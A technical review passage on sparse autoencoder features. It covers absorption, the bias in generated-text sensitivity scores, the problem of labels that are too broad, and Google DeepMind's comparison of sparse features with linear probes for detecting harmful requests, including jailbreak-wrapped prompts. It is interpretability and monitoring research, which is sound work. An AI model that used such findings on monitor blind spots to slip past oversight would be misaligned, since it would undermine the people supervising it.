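Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, but their score can stay high for an absorbed feature. Consider feature 6510, for words that start with S, and feature 1085, which replaces it on "short":

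- The 15 exemplars of 6510 have words such as "six", "stone" and "sister" marked, but never "short". The language model correctly infers that the feature responds to words that start with S, and writes ten texts containing such words. "Short" is unlikely to be one of them. Even if it is, another S word in the same text can activate the feature. The score is close to 100%.
- The exemplars of 1085 all contain "short", so the ten new texts do too. This score is also close to 100%.

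Chanin and colleagues call this kind of gap a "hole" in the feature's recall, and neither score reveals it. A hole can cover more than one word. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on 95% of tokens starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. If each of the ten texts had one randomly chosen S word, the feature would still fire on all ten about 60% of the time. With two such words per text, that would rise to about 97%.

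A short calculation shows which gaps the method can detect. (It is an illustration, not part of the paper.) Divide the concept into kinds of case. Let $c_j$ be the share of real cases that are of kind $j$, and $r_j$ the feature's recall on that kind. The true recall is

$$R = \sum_j c_j r_j$$

If the feature has perfect precision and the exemplars are a random sample of the texts on which it fires, kind $j$ makes up a share $c_j r_j / R$ of them. Suppose the language model copies these proportions exactly. The expected score is then

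$$\sum_j \frac{c_j r_j}{R} \, r_j = R + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{R}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of recall across the kinds of case, weighted by how common they are. The score equals the true recall only if the feature is equally reliable on every kind. Otherwise it is too high, because the kinds on which the feature fires most often are overrepresented among the exemplars.

| Pattern of missed cases | True recall | Expected score |
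|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases, at random | 10% | 10% |
| Every case except one kind, which makes up 10% of the concept | 10% | 100% |
| 10% of one half of the concept and 70% of the other | 60% | 75% |
| One word that makes up 5% of the concept, always missed | 95% | 100% |

For the kind of feature in the first row, testing with generated text is a clear improvement on the intruder test. A language model shown the feature's exemplars would write typical cases of the concept, and the feature would miss most of them, while its intruder score would barely change. In the other rows, the cases the feature misses follow a pattern, as they do in absorption, and the generated-text score is too high.

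Scores from real generated texts will differ from this calculation in both directions. A language model can generalise from "six" and "stone" to S words that are absent from the exemplars, which brings the score closer to the true recall. But ten of the 15 exemplars are the strongest activations, so they probably contain even fewer of the kinds on which the feature is unreliable. The score also ignores activation strength, so a partially absorbed case counts as a success if the feature fires at all.

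This helps to explain why the sensitivity scores are so much higher than the recall of less than 50% that Anthropic's researchers found for three features on filtered text. The researchers chose their texts by the concept, so their sample could include kinds of cases missing from the exemplars. The two studies also used different models and features, so the difference in their results doesn't measure the bias.

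Asking for more varied texts might find more of the gaps, but the test would again depend on the label. He and colleagues generate test sentences from a written explanation. Their prompt asks for varied contexts and subjects, and for sentences that cover different aspects of the described pattern. Given "words that start with S", a language model following this prompt might write sentences less like the exemplars. But the prompt also requires each sentence to match the description unambiguously, which favours easy cases. And if the description is too broad, the feature will fail for that reason alone.

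### Later work with rewritten text

Several studies from 2026 start from a single text and change its wording or context. This avoids having to infer what 15 exemplars have in common.

In the paraphrase test by Huang and colleagues, a larger $k$ made rare features less reliable, which seems to contradict the trend with L0 above. But the two tests differ considerably. Huang and colleagues trained the dictionary on single tokens but applied it to the average activation of all the tokens in a text. Even the features they called rare fired far more often than Tian and colleagues required. When they increased the width from about 16,000 to 65,000 in Gemma 2 9B, keeping $k$ at 64, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 67.2% to 64.7%. This agrees with Tian and colleagues about width, although the difference is small and comes from three training runs per width.

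Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a training penalty, which applies when a feature active on the original text does not score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the features just below the cutoff. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in a GPT-2 dictionary from 46.7% to 55.5% with almost no change in reconstruction error, so at least some of the missed paraphrases were not necessary for good reconstruction. The penalty did not help in Gemma 2 9B, where fewer inputs had features with close scores on either side of the cutoff. It also rewards the same kind of stability the test measures, and it would not restore "short" to an absorbed feature unless "short" appeared in a paraphrase of a text on which the feature fires.

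Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a smaller change. They took phrases such as "shovel", added up to five compatible adjectives, as in "yellow shovel", and recorded which features remained active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a feature for shovels should keep firing. Across 200 such sequences, they found a substantial mismatch between how much the active features changed and how much people would say the concept had changed. This result does not measure the recall of any one feature, because some features that stopped firing may have tracked something else, such as a noun that directly follows "a". In a TopK dictionary, new features can become active only by displacing others, so some losses are unavoidable.

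Changes further from the word also affect feature activations. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, edited either the words and punctuation of 1,000 prompts or the surrounding context and formatting. The changes to context and formatting had larger recurring effects in all 27 dictionaries they tested. Their measure includes both increases and decreases in activation, so it does not count missed cases. But the result suggests that short generated texts, which closely follow exemplars of about 21 tokens, test a feature under a narrower range of conditions than real documents would.

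## Whether the feature misses cases or the label is too broad

Every recall figure depends on a concept that somebody chose. A feature that fires on only half of all texts about brain science may track brain science and miss half the cases, or it may track something narrower, such as talk about neuroscience as a field of study, and fire on every instance of that. In the second case, the label is too broad and nothing is wrong with the feature.

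### How the label changes recall

Suppose a feature fires exactly when a narrow concept $N$ is present, and $N$ lies wholly inside a broader concept $C$. The feature's recall for $N$ is 100%. Its recall for $C$ is

$$P(F \mid C) = \frac{P(N)}{P(C)}$$

If 30% of brain science texts discuss the field itself (its books, courses and researchers), and the feature fires on all of those texts and no others, its recall is 30% under the label "brain science" and 100% under the label "brain science as a field". Its precision is 100% under both labels, so the exemplars give no reason to prefer either one.

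Every feature would have full recall if its label were "inputs on which this feature fires," so recall is informative only if a person can apply the label to a new text without running the model.

Anthropic's researchers partly accepted this objection when they used Claude to filter real text. They concluded that their loose labels described the features imperfectly, and that a feature might be only subtly related to the concept in its name. Some of the labels they gave Claude were also very broad. For the tourist attractions feature, Claude looked for "monuments and popular tourist destinations". The feature did not activate on one snippet that appears to be the narration of a film about Angkor Wat, the temple complex in Cambodia. The snippet describes the temple's moats and an invasion in 1177. Claude rated it 9 out of 10, but noted that it doesn't explicitly discuss tourism. A feature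 for places to visit could reasonably be inactive on this text.

### Why the two recall studies disagree

The same objection can explain why recall was below 50% for three features on filtered text but averaged 85% to 94% on generated text across Gemma Scope dictionaries. For example, a filter for brain science collects texts of every kind, and the feature for neuroscience as a field fires on 30% of them. A language model given 15 of the feature's exemplars writes ten more texts about courses and researchers, and the feature fires on nearly all of them. Both results are correct, but the first measures recall for brain science in general and the second for the narrower concept of neuroscience as a field.

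The filtering study's lenient rule for counting a feature as active can't explain the gap, since it should have raised the figures. But neither study ran both tests on the same features, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from broad labels.

A feature that always fires on some kinds of case within a concept and never on others would also have high precision and low recall. We can describe it either as a perfect detector of the kinds on which it fires or as an incomplete detector of the whole concept. The disagreement is about whether those kinds form a concept that a person could recognise.

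### Exceptions that no reader would guess

The exemplars of an absorbed feature often don't suggest a label narrow enough to match when it fires. In Chanin and colleagues' main example, the encoder's rule is "starts with S", except for "short". They call such firing patterns gerrymandered. A label with enough exceptions would fit any feature, but nobody would arrive at it by reading the exemplars.

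Some exceptions do have a pattern. Feature 3477, another feature for S, missed 682 test tokens, and the feature for "st" absorbed 306 of these. The label "starts with S, unless it contains 'st'" would explain at most those 306 and leave the other 376 unexplained.

To test this objection, someone could write a narrower label from one set of inputs and check it on another. If the narrower label predicts both where the feature fires and where it doesn't, the original label was too broad. "Starts with a capital L" would probably pass, but a list of exceptions would fail because it gives no prediction for words that aren't on it.

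There is also evidence that "starts with S" is a category the model uses, not just one that human readers impose. The probe and the ablations showed that the model's activations contained the first letter of "short" and that the model used it. In the toy model, where Chanin and colleagues set the true directions, the parent's feature had the right decoder direction even though it missed cases. A narrower label would describe when that feature fires, but it would no longer match the direction it adds.

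This is a good reply for cases of absorption, but absorption explained only a minority of the tokens that first-letter features missed. The label may be too broad for the non-English words among the rest. Anthropic's study had nothing equivalent to the probe or the ablations for brain science, so it can't show that the model treats a passage about nerve fibres and an advertisement for a neuroscience course as instances of one concept.

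### Texts that people can't tell apart from exemplars

A second reply doesn't depend on labels. In the blinded check by Tian and colleagues, people found most of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its exemplars. If readers can't tell these texts from the exemplars, they can't write a narrower label that fits the exemplars but excludes the texts.

However, a narrower concept may still exist, as it does for the base64 feature for encoded plain text. The ratings show that the exemplars don't convey where the feature stops firing. For someone who has only the exemplars, the result is in practice the same as if the feature missed cases at random.

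The reply also applies to few features, because most coherent ones passed the test. Because those texts closely imitated the exemplars, the ratings can't show whether a label such as "brain sciences" was too broad for the much more varied texts that a filter collects.

If the objection is right and a feature misses some instances because it tracks only part of a topic, other interpretable features should cover the rest. Anthropic's researchers found some that did, but no set that covered every clear instance. They inspected features by hand and left an automated search for later, so this is only weak evidence against the objection.

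### Two definitions of an interpretable feature

Chanin and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of "interpretable". They call a feature interpretable if it behaves as it appears to after a reasonable inspection of its activations, so a feature that seems to track a concept but has subtle exceptions doesn't count. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can distinguish activating from non-activating examples, even if the person can't put the difference into words.

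Both definitions require recall if they apply to every input. Let $J$ mean that a person who has studied the exemplars expects the feature to fire. To be right about every input, the person must satisfy two conditions:

$$P(J \mid F) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(F \mid J) = 1$$

The second condition is full recall, which means the feature fires on every instance of the concept that the person has learned from the exemplars. Feature 6510 fails this condition because it doesn't fire on "short", where a reader would expect it to. Chanin and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because the feature appears to respond to all S words but misses some.

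This also answers part of the objection about broad labels, because the concept now comes from what a careful reader would expect after seeing the exemplars, rather than from a label chosen in advance. A reader of the brain sciences exemplars might expect the feature to fire only on talk about the field itself. The feature could then meet both definitions despite its low recall for brain science in general.

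The usual tests are weaker than the definitions because they average over a sample with few missed cases. If a concept appears in 1% of texts and a feature has perfect precision and 10% recall, a reader who has learned the concept will be right about 99.1% of random texts. But when the reader expects the feature to fire, it does so only 10% of the time. An intruder test comes close to measuring the reader's accuracy on random texts. Paulo and Belrose's other test uses a small model to check whether activating texts resemble each other more than they resemble silent ones. It has the same weakness because it picks the silent texts at random.

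Paulo and Belrose also mention a test that would come closer to their definition. Researchers would replace a feature's real activations with predictions from people or language models while the model runs. If the predictions were good, the model would perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose had tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. Missed cases would affect the result, but so would false positives and errors in activation strength, so the test wouldn't isolate recall.

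### No single correct level of detail

The dispute over labels would be easier to settle if a model had one correct list of concepts. Researchers could then compare each feature with the matching entry. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this idea in two ways:

- In the first experiment, features from a larger dictionary went into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there. Others improved the smaller dictionary's performance, which shows that it had been incomplete.
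- The second experiment trained a sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of another. The larger dictionary's features often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not indivisible either.

Chanin and colleagues cite an earlier example of such a breakdown, in which a feature for Einstein separated into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If a feature for physicists does not activate on Einstein, someone who wants to detect physicists will count that as a missed case, but someone who regards Einstein as a separate concept may not.

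Leask recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for other ways to find canonical units. Recall is well defined once a task fixes the concept, because the feature either fires on each case of that concept or doesn't, but a recall figure without a stated concept has no clear meaning.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to specify what a whole dictionary should achieve. They call their ideal an "atomic interpretable unit" basis, a set of features that match concepts one to one at a stated level of detail. From this they derive five criteria. The table applies each to the earlier two-feature dictionary with complete absorption. (The last column is an illustration based on the definitions, not a result from the paper.)

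| Criterion | Usual measure | Dictionary with complete absorption |
|---|---|---|
| No two features for one concept | Similarity of decoder directions | 0.71, just above the main threshold of 0.7 |
| Every concept has a feature | Reconstruction error | Perfect reconstruction |
| Each feature has one concept | Whether an explanation predicts activation strength | Each feature fires within one concept |
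| No unused features | Firing frequency | Both features fire |
| Few features active per input | L0 | Lower than without absorption |

Only the first measure would give a warning, and it would barely do so. It would probably give none for the real pair, because feature 1085's similarity to the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12. A one-to-one match seems to imply that a feature should fire on all of its concept, but none of the five measures tests this directly. In experiments with 210 artificial dictionaries, Zhang and Wang checked whether each feature fired within a single known concept. They deliberately did not penalize incomplete coverage, so their score is closer to precision than to recall.

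Zhang and Wang also describe a case where the right concept depends on whether we look at a feature's inputs or its effects. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, feature 41902 fires on "the", and feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. In 18 prompts where neither feature was active, adding each direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

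The inputs that activate these two features suggest separate concepts, but their effects make them look like two parts of one feature, each missing the cases that the other covers. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, an average of 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. This is an upper limit on the rate of sharding among these pairs, because features that fire separately and have similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects.

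### Which uses need recall

Discovering an unexpected concept needs very little recall. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in a dataset when one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers would have found the flaw even if the feature had missed half of the questions. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 position paper by Peng and colleagues, which similarly argues that sparse features may do poorly on concepts given in advance and still be good for discovering unknown ones.

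Tracing a circuit, the chain of features through which a model computes an answer, requires much higher recall. Someone who traced the first-letter circuit only on words such as "six" would find feature 6510 but miss feature 1085, which takes its place on "short". Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a model's behaviour may take far more features than expected. Sharding causes a related problem, because a trace would show a different feature for each context even if the model did the same thing in all of them.

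Claiming that a concept is absent requires the most recall. Suppose a text has a 50% chance of containing the concept, and a feature with perfect precision doesn't activate on it. If the feature's recall is 90%, the chance that the concept is present falls to 9%. If its recall is 10%, the chance falls only to 47%, so the lack of activation is almost no evidence of absence. More texts would help if the misses were random, but not if the feature always misses the relevant kind of case, as feature 6510 always misses "short".

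The dispute about labels matters less for monitoring, because the monitor's purpose determines which concept has to be detected. If an operator wants to catch harmful requests, a feature that perfectly tracks only a narrower class of them is not enough on its own.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse features with ordinary linear probes on this task. They took activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, even if the model would have complied.

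The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. To make the task harder, the set also included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and dangerous-looking prompts that were harmless, for example because they asked only how many words the text contained. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks and disguises, to test whether each method worked on unfamiliar prompts.

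The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

- The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.
- The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed about half of the gap to the probe.
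- Groups of about 20 features could fit the training set and did nearly perfectly on validation data, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction, which draws on all the features, lost 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts with the original dictionary and 0.039 with the one trained further on chat data.

Missed cases could explain part of the single feature's poor result, but the published figures don't include recall, and recall can't be calculated from AUROC. For example, a feature that misses 20% of harmful prompts and never fires on harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.90, if ties count as half. A feature that fires equally strongly on every harmful prompt and on 20% of harmless ones has the same AUROC, though it misses no harmful prompts.

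The other results suggest additional causes. Groups of features did much better than single ones, as expected if the concept is divided among several features that each miss some cases. But those groups did well on familiar prompts and failed more often on new ones, which suggests they also fit patterns specific to the training data. Absorption can't easily explain the loss from the reconstruction either, because the absorbing feature still supplies the general concept's direction. That loss must come at least partly from information the whole dictionary discarded.

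Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and suspect that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, which would make it a poor label for any small group of features. The dictionary may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or left some out, or it may represent misleading patterns in the data just as well as useful ones. Only some of these explanations involve a feature that does not activate when its concept is present.

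The comparison may also have favoured the linear probe, because Smith and colleagues had used sparse features to remove flaws such as the question marks from the data. They note that other researchers found similar flaws without sparse features. They cite a parallel study of biology-related misuse in which sparse features had a slight advantage, so the result for harmful intent may not hold for every monitor. But the probe's near-perfect score shows that Gemma's activations contained the information about harmful intent, and no single feature captured it as well.
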